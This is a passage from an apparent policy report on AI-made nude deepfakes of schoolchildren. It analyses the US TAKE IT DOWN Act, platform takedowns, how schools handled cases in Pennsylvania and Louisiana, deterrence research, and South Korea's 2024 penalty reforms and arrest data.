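The result applies less directly to schoolgirls, because the women in the pictures were adults and the audit didn't test the separate, stricter rules that platforms apply to sexual images of children. Copyright would also be a poor way for a girl to get a picture removed. The copyright in a photograph belongs to whoever took it, and even if she took the selfie herself, her claim to a fake made from it is uncertain. X also sends the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture.

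In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. This is a reasonable reading, and it is the main argument for a law that gives reports of intimate images the same force as copyright complaints.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act: the offence

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) creates a criminal offense for people who publish intimate images and a duty for platforms that carry them. The offense took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025.

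The Act makes it a federal offence to use an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person under 18 with intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade them, or to arouse anyone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with two for an image of an adult. Threatening to publish a forgery of a minor carries up to 30 months. An image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture, so a crude fake may fall outside the offence however much it hurts the victim.

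The offence doesn't apply to images that already count as child pornography under federal law, which carries much heavier penalties. That older law requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a lascivious display of the genitals. The new one also covers simple nudity, such as a fake topless picture, so for minors it mainly applies to images that the older law doesn't cover.

The Act doesn't make it an offence to create an image, and it is unclear which kinds of sharing it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that Congress didn't define "publish". If the word has its ordinary meaning of making something public, sending the picture to one friend may not count. At least one court has read publishing to include direct messages, but in a case about a different provision. Courts may resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.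 It is therefore least clear that the offence covers sharing with a few friends in a private chat, which rewards a schoolboy most directly.

Under the Act, it is not an offence to show an image to the police or to share it in a way reasonably intended to help the girl in it.

### The 48-hour duty

Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to offer a way to request removal. The girl, or someone she authorises, such as a parent, must sign the request, say where the image is, state in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. This last requirement could matter a good deal, because Li and colleagues had found in a preliminary test that when they reported only one copy of an image, X left an identical one up.

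The duty covers services open to the public that mainly carry what their users post, and sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) includes messaging apps among the services covered and treats real and fake images alike. The Congressional Research Service was less sure that the duty covers fakes, because this part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions" while the criminal part names digital forgeries separately. It also noted that a forgery could be read as one kind of intimate depiction, which seems the more natural reading.

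Removal within 48 hours is quick compared with what the audit found, but slow for a picture spreading through a school. If the rate at which people see a picture halves every 12 hours, 94% of the views would happen before the deadline, even if the girl reported it the moment it went up. With removal after 20 hours, the average for copyright reports in the audit, the figure would be about 69%. The remaining views still matter to her because they include strangers, future classmates and anyone who searches for her name years later, but by then the boy would already have got the reaction he wanted.

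### Enforcement so far

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. If X ignored 25 valid requests today, as it ignored the 25 reports in the audit, it could owe about $1.3 million.

Most large platforms had a reporting route by the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 of them and found some way to report on all but Apple's. Some routes were hard to find. Indicator found no option specific to deepfakes inside the Snapchat or TikTok apps, both popular with teenagers, though TikTok had an online form. These findings don't show whether platforms act on reports. The obvious test would be to repeat the X audit, which no one seems to have done since the duty began.

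In May 2026 the FTC also sent letters warning 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The letters were not a formal finding. The removal duty requires such companies to take down published images on request, but not to stop producing them.

By late September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints, and the agency had apparently not announced a lawsuit or penalty under the Act. Four months is a short time to build a case, so the lack of action is weak evidence either way.

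Criminal enforcement has so far involved adults. FOSI describes the first known prosecution, of a man who made more than 700 explicit AI images of women and sent them to the women's employers. In June the Justice Department seized sites that had published forged nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three forums they followed, and they concluded that awareness of the law had not led to deterrence. But their data end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they tested the effect of announcing the law, not of enforcing it.

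### Objections to the Act

The most serious complaint is that platforms will remove too much. They have two days to decide, face a large fine if they wrongly keep an image up, and are immune if they wrongly take one down in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic, and she worries about false reports against transgender people, sex workers and political speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act gives the person who posted an image no way to contest the decision, whereas copyright law lets them answer a complaint.

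This objection is much weaker for images of children. No one has a legitimate interest in keeping a realistic nude of a fourteen-year-old online, so a removal could be wrongful only if the picture isn't what the complainant says it is. A pupil could misuse the form to take down a rival's ordinary photograph, but that does far less harm than leaving a fake nude up. Supporters can also point out that companies already run fast removal systems for copyright and for child abuse material. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* makes the same point and calls on companies to publish how many requests they receive and what they do with them.

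Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether platforms remove too much or too little. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates are concerned about how companies decide what to remove. In *The Take It Down Act Is US Law*, written for the digital rights group that also published the report on search warnings, Branum wanted companies to be more open and to use complaint data to make fewer mistakes. She later told CyberScoop that some of the FTC's approach, such as its demand for simple reporting options, matched good practice.

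Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Platforms may challenge the duty in court under the First Amendment or Section 230, which protects them from liability for what users post. No court seems to have settled either question.

The larger problem is that the law misses many peer-made images. It depends on complaints, and Indicator points out that many fakes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups that the victim can't see. A platform also can't search encrypted chats for identical copies. Li told Hindi that even where the law works well, victims still have to find, document and report the images, and do it again when they reappear.

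### Whether a smaller audience means fewer makers

No published study has tested whether any of these measures affects the number of images that pupils make, so the sixth prediction remains open. The earlier example of a thousand pupils, in which 120 made an image and 78 showed it to someone, allows a rough estimate of the effect. If a prompt stopped a fifth of the sharing, about 62 pupils would still show an image, but the number who made one would stay at 120 because the prompt appears only after the image exists.

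Obstacles to sharing reduce the making of images only if boys expect to lose their audience. Suppose half of the 78 would not have made images without an audience, and a fifth of that half know in advance that the app will hinder sharing and give up. That removes about eight makers, or 7%. These figures are invented, but the effect on making will nearly always be smaller than the effect on sharing. Boys who make many images would learn about the obstacle soonest, so the number of images could fall by a larger percentage than the number of makers.

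The Twitter experiment is the best evidence that such learning happens, since people who saw the prompt later wrote fewer offensive tweets. But some adolescents who make deepfakes never want an audience, and only measures that stop the image from appearing, such as a block on the device or a refusal by the tool, would affect them.

The town-by-town trial suggested for warnings could test the rest of the prediction, with a forwarding prompt in place of the warning. The survey of pupils should ask makers whether, before they started, they had meant to show the picture to anyone. It should also ask who found out, because slowing sharing could make adults less likely to hear of the image. A picture sent to one friend instead of a group of thirty reaches 29 fewer people who might object or tell a teacher.

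## Schools and classmates as guardians: the American cases

The friends who see a fake nude are the maker's audience, but routine activity theory also counts them as possible guardians, along with teachers, parents and the police. In the best-documented American school cases, some classmates knew about the images before any adult did. After somebody spoke up, the police sometimes found out within a day, but in one case it took six months.

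These cases are a skewed sample. In April 2026 the magazine WIRED and Indicator published a count of publicly reported cases since 2023. According to a summary by the radio station WCBM, the cases involved almost 90 schools and at least 600 pupils. Nearly 30 cases were in North America, more than 20 in Europe, more than ten in South America and about a dozen in Australia and East Asia. Three American schools with 60, 44 and more than 30 victims would make up over a fifth of the 600. Journalists mostly hear about cases that had many victims or that a school handled badly. If a friend objects and the boy deletes the picture, the case goes unreported. The reported cases can therefore show how guardians fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often guardians succeed.

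### How fast adults moved

Four cases have a usable timeline. The figures for Lancaster come from the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, and those for Louisiana come mainly from *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information* (2025), a joint statement by the Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office and the school district. Most of what is public about the other two comes from parents interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026).

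| School | What the boys made | From first report to police | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster Country Day, Pennsylvania | 347 images and videos of 60 victims, 59 of them under 18 | About six months | Two boys on probation, 28 months after the first report |
| Newtown Middle School (Council Rock district), Pennsylvania | Images of 11 victims | Five days, according to parents | A court found two boys delinquent; the district transferred them |
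| Sixth Ward Middle School, Louisiana | Images of eight pupils and two adults | Same day | The school expelled a victim who hit a boy; police charged two boys |
| Radnor High School, Pennsylvania | Videos of five girls, which police never recovered | The next day | Police charged one boy with harassment |

### The Lancaster tip

Lancaster Country Day is a private school of about 600 pupils. Two 14-year-old boys there used AI to make sexual images of girls from photographs taken from social media, yearbooks and video chats. They swapped the images in a private chat on Discord, a messaging platform. In November 2023 one of them posted an image, apparently by mistake, in a chat room that included other pupils.

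One of those pupils acted as a guardian. According to USA Today's *Two boys made deepfake porn of 60 girls* (2026), he deleted the picture, left the chat and filed an anonymous report, though the district attorney says he removed the boy from the chat. He used Safe2Say Something, a tip line run by the state attorney general, and named a pupil who was rumoured to have nude AI images of others. The school received the report.

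The head later told police that the accused boy had denied the allegation, according to an affidavit described in *A teen boy has been removed from school* (Scolforo, 2024). The school did not call the police or the state's child abuse hotline, and the boys went on making images. The criminal investigation began only after parents contacted the police in May 2024. The school reported to the hotline on 4 June.

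Nobody suspected the second boy until November 2024. One of the girls depicted says in The Star's *Student in US who experienced 'deepest violation' from AI nudes speaks out* (2024) that he had been her friend for years and was still texting her and visiting her house until early that month. By then, most of the school's 225 older pupils had walked out in protest at how it had handled the case. The head of the school and the president of its board left within days.

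In March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children. The court ordered six months' probation, 60 hours of community service, $12,000 towards the victims' counselling and no contact with the victims, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. Scolforo's (2026) *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* reports that the judge said that adults would probably have gone to state prison, and that the boys could have the case erased after two years if they stayed out of trouble.

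Prediction 5 is that certain and quick discovery deters more than severe punishment. At Lancaster the possible penalty was severe, since each boy faced 59 counts of a serious felony, but discovery was uncertain and slow. The first boy knew from late 2023 that someone had reported him and that a denial had ended the matter. If anything, this should have lowered his estimate of the risk, and he carried on. That fits the prediction, although a single case can't show what he would have done if the school had called the police.

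### What the delay may have cost

Neither the prosecutors nor the families' lawsuit say how many of the 347 images existed when the tip arrived. The lawsuit says that the boys had started by November 2023 at the latest and continued until at least May 2024. If the tip came in the middle of November and the boys worked at a steady pace until the end of May, the split depends on when they began:

| The boys began | Images made before the tip | Images made after it |
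|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the tip | 25 | 322 |
| Three months before | 110 | 237 |
| Nine months before | 201 | 146 |

If a prompt response had ended the activity a month after the tip, between 120 and 270 of the images would not have been made. The share of girls spared would probably have been smaller than the share of images prevented, because the boys made many pictures of some girls and few of others. One girl described her police file as "book-thick", and later pictures may often have shown girls the boys had already depicted.

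These estimates assume that the police could have acted on a rumour, which seems plausible. In 2024 investigators obtained a warrant for the boy's phone partly on a mother's account of what her daughter had told her. When police searched Discord's records, they found the images and the conversations between the two boys, so an early search would probably have exposed both boys. Pennsylvania's specific law on AI-made abuse images didn't take effect until December 2024, but prosecutors charged these boys with older offences and could have done so a year earlier.

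The estimates also assume that intervening would have made the boys stop. The images seem to have stopped in May 2024, when families found out, although police did not seize the phone until August. Exposure may therefore have been enough without an arrest, and a call to the girls' parents in November 2023 might have had the same effect.

### Whose job it was to act

Thirteen of the girls and 18 parents are suing the school in federal court. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) summarises the complaint as amended on 23 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the school's investigation involved little more than interviewing the accused boy, and that staff checked no devices, questioned no other pupils and told no parents. It also alleges that staff discouraged pupils from talking to the police and that an assistant head told parents "boys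 will be boys". No court has made findings on these claims.

In July, the school asked the court to dismiss the case. According to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026), the school argues that the tip had already reached law enforcement, because the attorney general's office runs Safe2Say and could have passed it to the local police. The school also says it investigated and reported its findings to that office in December 2023. The district attorney found that the school had not notified law enforcement at that time. The two accounts may differ mainly over whether a tip line counts as law enforcement.

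In either version, an adult institution had the tip but no detective received it. The attorney general's office could assume that the school was dealing with it, and the school could assume that the office would call if it was serious. A second guardian can make the first less effective if each leaves the job to the other. Routine activity theory does little to explain this problem because it was built around single guardians, such as a neighbour or a shopkeeper.

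State law also did not require the school to act. The district attorney decided not to charge any employee because Pennsylvania's reporting law exempted harm done by one child to another, except for a list of offences that did not include those in this case. She asked legislators to close the gap. A bill to do so passed the state Senate unanimously in November 2025 and was before the House in February 2026.

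### When adults respond the same day

A quick response was not enough to protect the girls in Louisiana. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, reconstruct the day from a disciplinary hearing. At about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls told the school counsellor about rumours of nude images. Staff questioned pupils, but none admitted anything. The sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing; the pictures were on Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after someone views them. By the afternoon the principal doubted that the images existed.

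Fifteen minutes after the principal's last check, one of the girls boarded the school bus and saw a classmate showing the images to a friend. She hit the boy, and others joined in. The district superintendent later said that video from the bus showed at least half a dozen pupils circulating the images. Officers got the search warrants that turned up the images only after a recording of the fight had spread on Facebook and people had demanded punishment.

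The district expelled the girl for 89 school days. Three weeks after the fight, police charged the first boy with ten counts of disseminating AI images, and they charged a second boy in December. In November the school board let her return on probation, though KPEL reports that it upheld the expulsion. It is unclear whether the school punished the boy. The girl's lawyer knew of no discipline, while Straight Arrow News' *How deepfake nudes of a Louisiana teen led to her expulsion* says he moved to another school.

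The district says that it followed its procedures and that officials had no reason to delay the end of the school day. But the adults were looking for proof, which a guardian doesn't need in order to intervene. Putting a member of staff on the bus, or giving the boy the girls had named a different ride home, would have required few resources and accused nobody. Situational crime prevention would favour measures like these because they change the place where the pupils meet.

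At Radnor, five girls in their first year of high school heard on the evening of 2 December 2025 that a classmate had made sexual videos of them. Their parents emailed the school the next morning, and the school says it contacted the police and child welfare services that day. The police told the parents that the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, but the parents didn't believe that this was all. By then he no longer had the app or the videos on his phone. The police also told the parents that they had not demanded records from the app or any social media company. In January the district told families that the police had seen no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later the police announced that they had charged a boy with harassment.

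On 14 March 2025, boys at Newtown Middle School in the Council Rock district told the principal about images of their classmates. According to the parents, the principal met the accused boy and his father, and the school called the police five days later. The parents think the delay gave the boys time to delete evidence. But the police then demanded records from Snapchat, and those records produced images of 11 victims and revealed a second boy.

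The school that called the police within a day ended up with no images, while the one that waited five days ended up with images and a second offender. Two cases are too few to establish why the outcomes differed, but the most likely reason is a demand for the company's records. Messages that disappear from a phone may remain on a server for a while, so acting quickly matters for evidence as well as deterrence.

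Other American cases add to the failures, but their timelines are unclear. NCMEC's *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) describes a high school in Cascade, Iowa, where prosecutors charged four boys over nude images of 44 girls. The girls say that when the school told their families, it warned them not to talk about it. Focal News, a small local site, reports in *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) that boys at Marvin Ridge Middle School in North Carolina face juvenile charges over images they made from a softball photograph. The report relies mostly on two mothers' accounts. Belefanti's *China Spring student accused of creating AI generated photos* (2026) covers an allegation in Texas that rests on a parent's call to a television station.

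### Classmates as audience and as guardians

In these cases, boys were often the ones who told others about the images. A boy filed the Lancaster report, boys went to the principal at Newtown, and the girls at Radnor and in Louisiana first heard about the images from boys. These cases suggest that a boy's friends do not always protect him.

At Radnor, one boy wrote in a group chat that nobody should tell the girls' parents. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* describes messages in which friends of the accused boy evidently knew about the app he had been using. According to one of the girls, his friends later said they had seen nothing. The accused boy had spent $250 on the app, and his parents took away his phone over the money, but he hadn't told them what it was for. As the theory predicts, the cost drew in the adults best placed to restrain him, but it didn't reveal what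 he was doing.

Williams (2024), in *Minors Are On the Frontlines of the Sexual Deepfake Epidemic*, quotes the sociologist Anna Gjika, who argues that boys collect and share sexual images of girls to gain status with other boys. If so, a boy who reports a picture may lose status himself. A case at Westfield High School in New Jersey brought the problem to national attention in late 2023. Boys there shared images of more than 30 girls in several group chats, which means that many pupils must have had the chance to object. Afterwards the principal wrote to parents urging them to talk to their children about what they post, save and share. Under the fourth prediction, a general message like this should do less than a prompt at the moment somebody receives a picture.

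Victims are also less likely to tell anyone than people expect. Only about a third of the victims in Thorn's survey had told a parent or trusted relative, whereas nearly twice that share of the other respondents expected that they would if it happened to them. About 70 of the 1,200 respondents had been victims, so the true figure for victims could be anywhere from 23% to 45%, but even 45% is well below what the others expected of themselves.

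Part of the gap may be harmless, because some victims dealt with the image in other ways. *More Teens Than You Think Have Been 'Deepfake' Targets* (Banerji, 2025) says that 60% of victims who sought help reported the image online or blocked the person who made it. But 16% of victims sought no help because they feared shame, blamed themselves or thought nobody would believe them. The fear of not being believed has some basis, since the Louisiana principal told the disciplinary hearing that "kids lie a lot". A pupil who saw a victim expelled before anyone charged the boys would have another reason to keep quiet.

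### How much schools know and how ready they are

A September 2024 survey of American public schools by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 15% of high school students and 11% of teachers knew of at least one sexually explicit or intimate deepfake of someone connected with their school. Fortune (2025) reported both figures. Williams adds that the student share represents about 2.3 million teenagers in a single school year.

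The press has heard of very few of these incidents. Even if each of the nearly 30 known North American cases had occurred at a school of 1,000 pupils who all knew about it, that would account for only 30,000 teenagers, or about one in 77 of the 2.3 million. Some respondents will have been repeating rumours, and some of the images will have shown teachers, but the survey, like Thorn's, suggests that most incidents stay inside the school.

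Teachers were nearly as likely as students to know of such an image, so at many schools adults who could act as guardians do hear about some of these images. In the same survey, about six in ten teachers didn't know their school's procedures for dealing with real or fake sexual images, and 16% said their training covered how to protect the privacy of a pupil in a deepfake. Only 13% of students said their school had explained that sharing such images harms the person shown.

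Little seems to have improved since. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (2026) presents new data from Education Week's research centre showing that many educators still know little about the risk. The Louisiana district's cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, before easy-to-use deepfake tools existed.

### Turning bystanders into capable guardians

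A classmate needs a trusted place to report, and needs to know about it before he sees a picture. Education Week's *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI ‘Deepfakes’* (2024) passes on the advice that schools should tell pupils what to do, such as going to the counsellor if they are afraid to tell a parent, as well as what not to do. Anonymity helps a boy who fears for his standing with his friends, but it makes follow-up harder because staff can't easily ask him which chat room he meant. Reporting worked as intended in the Lancaster case but achieved nothing, which suggests that a tip line's usefulness depends on how the person who reads its messages responds.

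A school therefore needs a rule that tells staff what to do when a report comes in. Three parts of it follow fairly directly from the cases:

- Staff pass on a credible report the same day, whether or not they have seen an image. They should not have to find the picture or get the accused boy to confess first.
- Somebody asks the police to secure the company's records before they expire.
- The school separates the accused pupil from the girls at once, as a precaution and not as a punishment.

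Guidance from the Online Child Exploitation Prevention Initiative, an American partnership of police and child protection groups, adds care for the victim. According to *False Images, Real Harm* (Gallagher, 2025), it recommends counselling, help with getting images removed, and accountability suited to the maker's age. Gallagher's organisation helped to found the partnership, and nobody seems to have tested the guidance. As with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, help with removal is of little use until the victim knows where the image is.

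Under mandatory reporting, heads could no longer choose whether to report, which should make discovery more certain. The objection is that it ties every report to the criminal law. Florida prosecutors charged two boys aged 13 and 14 with felonies over images of their classmates, and Gjika thinks they would have been treated less harshly for sharing real ones. Pupils who know that telling the counsellor means calling the police may hesitate to report a friend. The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts that police involvement can deter but says it can't be the main response. Prediction 5 points towards a compromise in which schools must report quickly but most first-time makers face a prompt, modest consequence. In Lancaster, by contrast, the consequence was a 59-count felony case that ended when the boys were 16.

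Schools also disagree about how much to tell pupils beforehand. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that alerting children to these apps could lead some of them to seek one out, but that the publicity about Grok had probably made it pointless to keep quiet about them. A rule can avoid most of this risk by describing the act and the consequences without naming a tool.

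No one appears to have evaluated whether any reporting route, reporting law or school rule reduces peer-made deepfakes. The closest evidence concerns sexual harassment and violence between pupils. In a trial in 30 New York City middle schools, published by Bruce Taylor, Nan Stein and colleagues in 2013, schools received lessons, building measures, both or neither. The building measures included posters encouraging pupils to report, formal agreements that kept an offender away from a victim, and extra staff in places that pupils had marked on a map as unsafe. Sexual violence between pupils fell in schools with the building measures, with or without the lessons, while the lessons alone had no clear effect.

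Situational crime prevention predicts this pattern, and the pupils were about the same age as those in Louisiana. But staff in New York could stand in an unsafe corridor, and they cannot do the same in a private chat. The measures most likely to carry over are those applied during the school day, when pupils show one another their phones and a victim has to sit near the boy who made the picture.

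## Criminal penalties for young offenders: South Korea and Spain

South Korea and Spain offer a rough test of the fifth prediction, that quick and certain discovery deters more than severe punishment. In the autumn of 2024, South Korea raised its penalties for sexual deepfakes, made it a crime to look at them and began a national crackdown in which most of the people arrested were teenagers. Spain's best-known case ended in a year's probation and compulsory classes.

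### What deterrence research has found

Criminologists divide deterrence into the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. In a 2013 review, the American criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that certainty matters much more than severity, and that making long sentences longer deters very little. He found good evidence only for the certainty of being caught, not of being charged or convicted afterwards. He also thought that police work better when their presence stops a crime from happening, which makes them capable guardians, than when they catch people afterwards.

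Later research mostly supports this. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, who reviewed economists' studies in 2017, found that crime falls when there are more police but that the evidence on longer sentences is weaker. Harsher penalties do have some effect, though. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Francesco Drago and colleagues found that each extra month left on the old sentence cut a former prisoner's chance of reoffending by about 1.3%.

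Sentences become much harsher at the age when adult courts take over, so a change in offending at that age can show whether harsher penalties deter adolescents. David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records and found that serious offending fell by about 2% when young people turned 18, and they could rule out a fall of 11% or more. An earlier study by Steven Levitt compared American states and found a larger drop where adult courts were much harsher than juvenile ones, so the question remains open.

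Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran followed serious young offenders in two American cities and found that being arrested raised their estimate of the risk only slightly, by about 6%. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined 29 trials, covering more than 7,000 young people, that compared formal processing by the juvenile justice system with diversion or release. Formal processing did not reduce later offending and seems to have increased it slightly.

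Nearly all of this deterrence research concerns theft, violence and drugs, and no study seems to have measured whether penalties deter teenagers from making fake nudes. Teenagers can make these images at home, where police do not patrol, so detection has to come afterwards, through a classmate, a victim or a company's records.

### The Telegram rooms and the school lists

In 2019 South Korean journalists and police uncovered the "Nth rooms", chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram whose operators blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos. In March 2020 parliament made it a specific offence to make or distribute sexual deepfakes. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) traces four waves of such abuse in South Korea since the 1990s, each built on a new technology and followed by new laws.

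In May 2024 the press reported on Telegram rooms where men made and shared sexual images of women they knew, often from the same university. A second university case came to light on 19 August. The Korea Times (2024) reported that on 25 August somebody posted a list on X of hundreds of schools and universities where students were supposedly victims. On 28 August the police began a seven-month crackdown.

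Estimates of the scale differ widely. Cha and colleagues write of victims in more than 500 schools, while Ellwood (2025), in *Behind the Screens*, gives more than 400 schools and over 10,000 victims. The lists depended largely on tips from the public. The education ministry's counts, which include only people who came forward to schools or officials, are much lower:

| Counted from January 2024 to | Victims | Of whom pupils |
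|---|---|---|
| 27 August | 196 | 186 |
| 6 September | 617 | 588 |
| 11 October | 850 | 814 |

The last row comes from *Cumulative 814 Students Victimized by 'Deepfake' Sexual Exploitation Materials* in The Asia Business Daily. The September figures come from 백 and 박 (2025), *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for the women's and family foundation of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. The total since January tripled in ten days. Boys can't have made twice as many images in those ten days as in the previous eight months, so most of the increase must be older cases that victims had not yet reported or did not know about.

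Until then, offenders had little reason to expect serious consequences. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* reports that police suspended 38.2% of their deepfake investigations in 2023, usually because they couldn't identify or find a suspect, compared with 10.9% for all digital sex crimes. 백 and 박 describe offenders as sure that they wouldn't be caught and that any punishment would be light. They cite a study of 152 first-instance judgments in which 47.2% of offenders received suspended sentences and 42.8% went to prison. Most of these offenders were adults.

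### What the 2024 law changed

In September 2024, 6,000 women protested in Seoul, demanding punishment for people who make, distribute or watch sexual deepfakes. Parliament passed the first amendments on 26 September, and they took effect on 16 October.

| Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake | Up to 5 years in prison, if the maker meant to distribute it | Up to 7 years, whatever he meant to do with it |
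| Distributing it | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Distributing it online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing it | No specific offence | Up to 3 years |

Removing the test of intent matters more for pupils than the two extra years. Under the old wording, a boy who only kept the picture on his phone, as some of the American makers Thorn surveyed had done, might have committed no offence under this law.

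But the table understates how severe the law already was when the victim was a child. A separate Korean law on the sexual exploitation of minors sets minimum prison terms of five years for making exploitative material, three for distributing it and one for possessing or viewing it. The police also count deepfakes of under-age victims under that law. A boy of 15 who made a fake nude of a classmate in 2023 therefore already faced, on paper, a heavier sentence than any the reform introduced for making one. If heavy statutory sentences deterred teenagers, South Korea should have had very few cases by August 2024.

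The risk of getting caught probably changed more. Telegram had long ignored Korean police, but in September 2024 it apologised to the media regulator and removed videos the regulator had reported, and soon afterwards it began handing over user data. The 2024 amendments also let officers investigating crimes against minors hide their identity before getting approval in urgent cases. *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* (설) reports that undercover work in cases with adult victims was to begin in June 2025. In one such operation, a court let police in Busan go undercover in a Telegram room in December 2025. This led them to a serving police officer in Seoul, who presumably knew the penalties better than most people. According to *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속* (채, 2026), police detained him for making fake nudes of people he knew and holding about 5,600 illegal files.

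Detection still has large gaps. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) describes an August 2026 forum at which police said that foreign messaging services and platforms had answered 58% of their 26,697 requests for data. Kim points out that police normally have to tell a minor's parents about an investigation, and that some girls drop their complaint when they hear this.

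### Arrests and the share of teenagers

The police figures cover overlapping periods and their definitions changed over time, so the rows below don't form a consistent yearly series. "Under 14" means children aged 10 to 13. Korean courts cannot punish them as criminals, but a juvenile court can place them under supervision or in an institution.

| Period | Reports | Arrests | Teenagers | Under 14 |
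|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepfakes only* | | | | |
| 2023 | 180 | 120 | 76% | – |
| 1 January to 25 October 2024 | 964 | 506 | 81% | 15% |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | – | 963 | 69% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,827 | 1,438 | 62% | – |
| *All online sexual offences* | | | | |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 4,413 | 3,557 | 48% | – |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-May 2026 | – | 1,506 | 47% | – |

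The second row comes from a later report by The Korea Times (2024), the third from 설, and the last from NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). The figures for November 2024 to October 2025 combine two reports, Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) and one by The Korea Herald. Moon (2025) warns in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* that the police count for that period defines deepfake crime broadly and includes some cases of blackmail and deception that involve AI.

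Police arrested about 42 teenagers a month in the first ten months of 2024 and about 75 a month in the year from that November. The teenage share of arrests still fell, from 81% to 62%, because adult arrests rose faster, from about ten a month to 45. The new offences of possessing and viewing deepfakes may have led to more adult arrests, as may the data from Telegram.

If the counts for different periods are comparable, subtracting one from another gives a rough estimate of 140 deepfake arrests a month between November 2024 and March 2025, and 105 a month from April to October, after the crackdown ended. Arrests for all online sexual offences fell from an average of 296 a month in the year to October 2025 to about 250 a month in the following six months. Either fall could mean less offending or less policing.

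### Why a rise after a reform is hard to read

The number of cases the police solve is the product of three things:

solved cases = offences × share reported × share of reports solved

A reform can change the number of offences, the share reported and the share solved all at once, and only the change in the number of offences shows whether it prevented any. For online sexual offences as a whole, Financial News gives enough detail to isolate the effect of the share solved. In the year from November 2024, reports rose by 35%, from 3,270 to 4,413, and the share solved rose from 69.5% to 77.3%, a relative increase of 11%. Together these account for the 50% rise in solved cases (1.35 × 1.11 ≈ 1.50), and roughly a quarter of that rise came from better detection. The rest came from more reports, which could mean more offences or more willingness to report them.

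The timing of the reports shows how strongly publicity affects them. These daily averages, for deepfakes only, come from the same sources or follow from their totals:

| Period | Reports a day |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 |
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 1.9 |
| 7 to 13 September 2024 | 17.6 |
| 18 to 25 October 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 5.0 |

The drop from 17.6 to 2.9 reports a day during the crackdown is not clear evidence that policing worked. Reports would have fallen anyway once the backlog of older cases had come in, and 2.9 a day was still above the rate before the scandal. The higher average over the next year may partly reflect the broader definition and the new offences, since looking at a sexual deepfake only became a reportable crime in October 2024.

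Other evidence suggests that offending itself grew in 2024. 백 and 박 reproduce police statistics in which cases under the deepfake law more than tripled, from 168 in 2023 to 550 in 2024, while illegal filming rose by only 6%. If Koreans had simply become more willing to report all sexual offences, filming cases should have jumped too. But the publicity was about deepfakes, so it may have affected only the reporting of deepfakes.

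Evidence from after the reform is more mixed. The national support centre for victims of digital sex crimes helped 2,874 people aged 19 or under in 2024 and 3,052 in 2025, a rise of 6% (Jung, 2026, *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*). This is much slower than the 35% rise in police reports, so some of the police increase may come from investigators finding more cases rather than from more children being harmed. The support for this is weak, because the centre's figures cover all digital sex crimes and its staff can handle only so many people.

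Police could use their existing records to count offences by the date the suspect made the image, which they often know from his phone, instead of the date someone reported it. They could also publish separate figures for cases that victims reported and cases that officers found through undercover work or a company's data. These figures would still leave out images that nobody discovers, so researchers would also need an anonymous survey.

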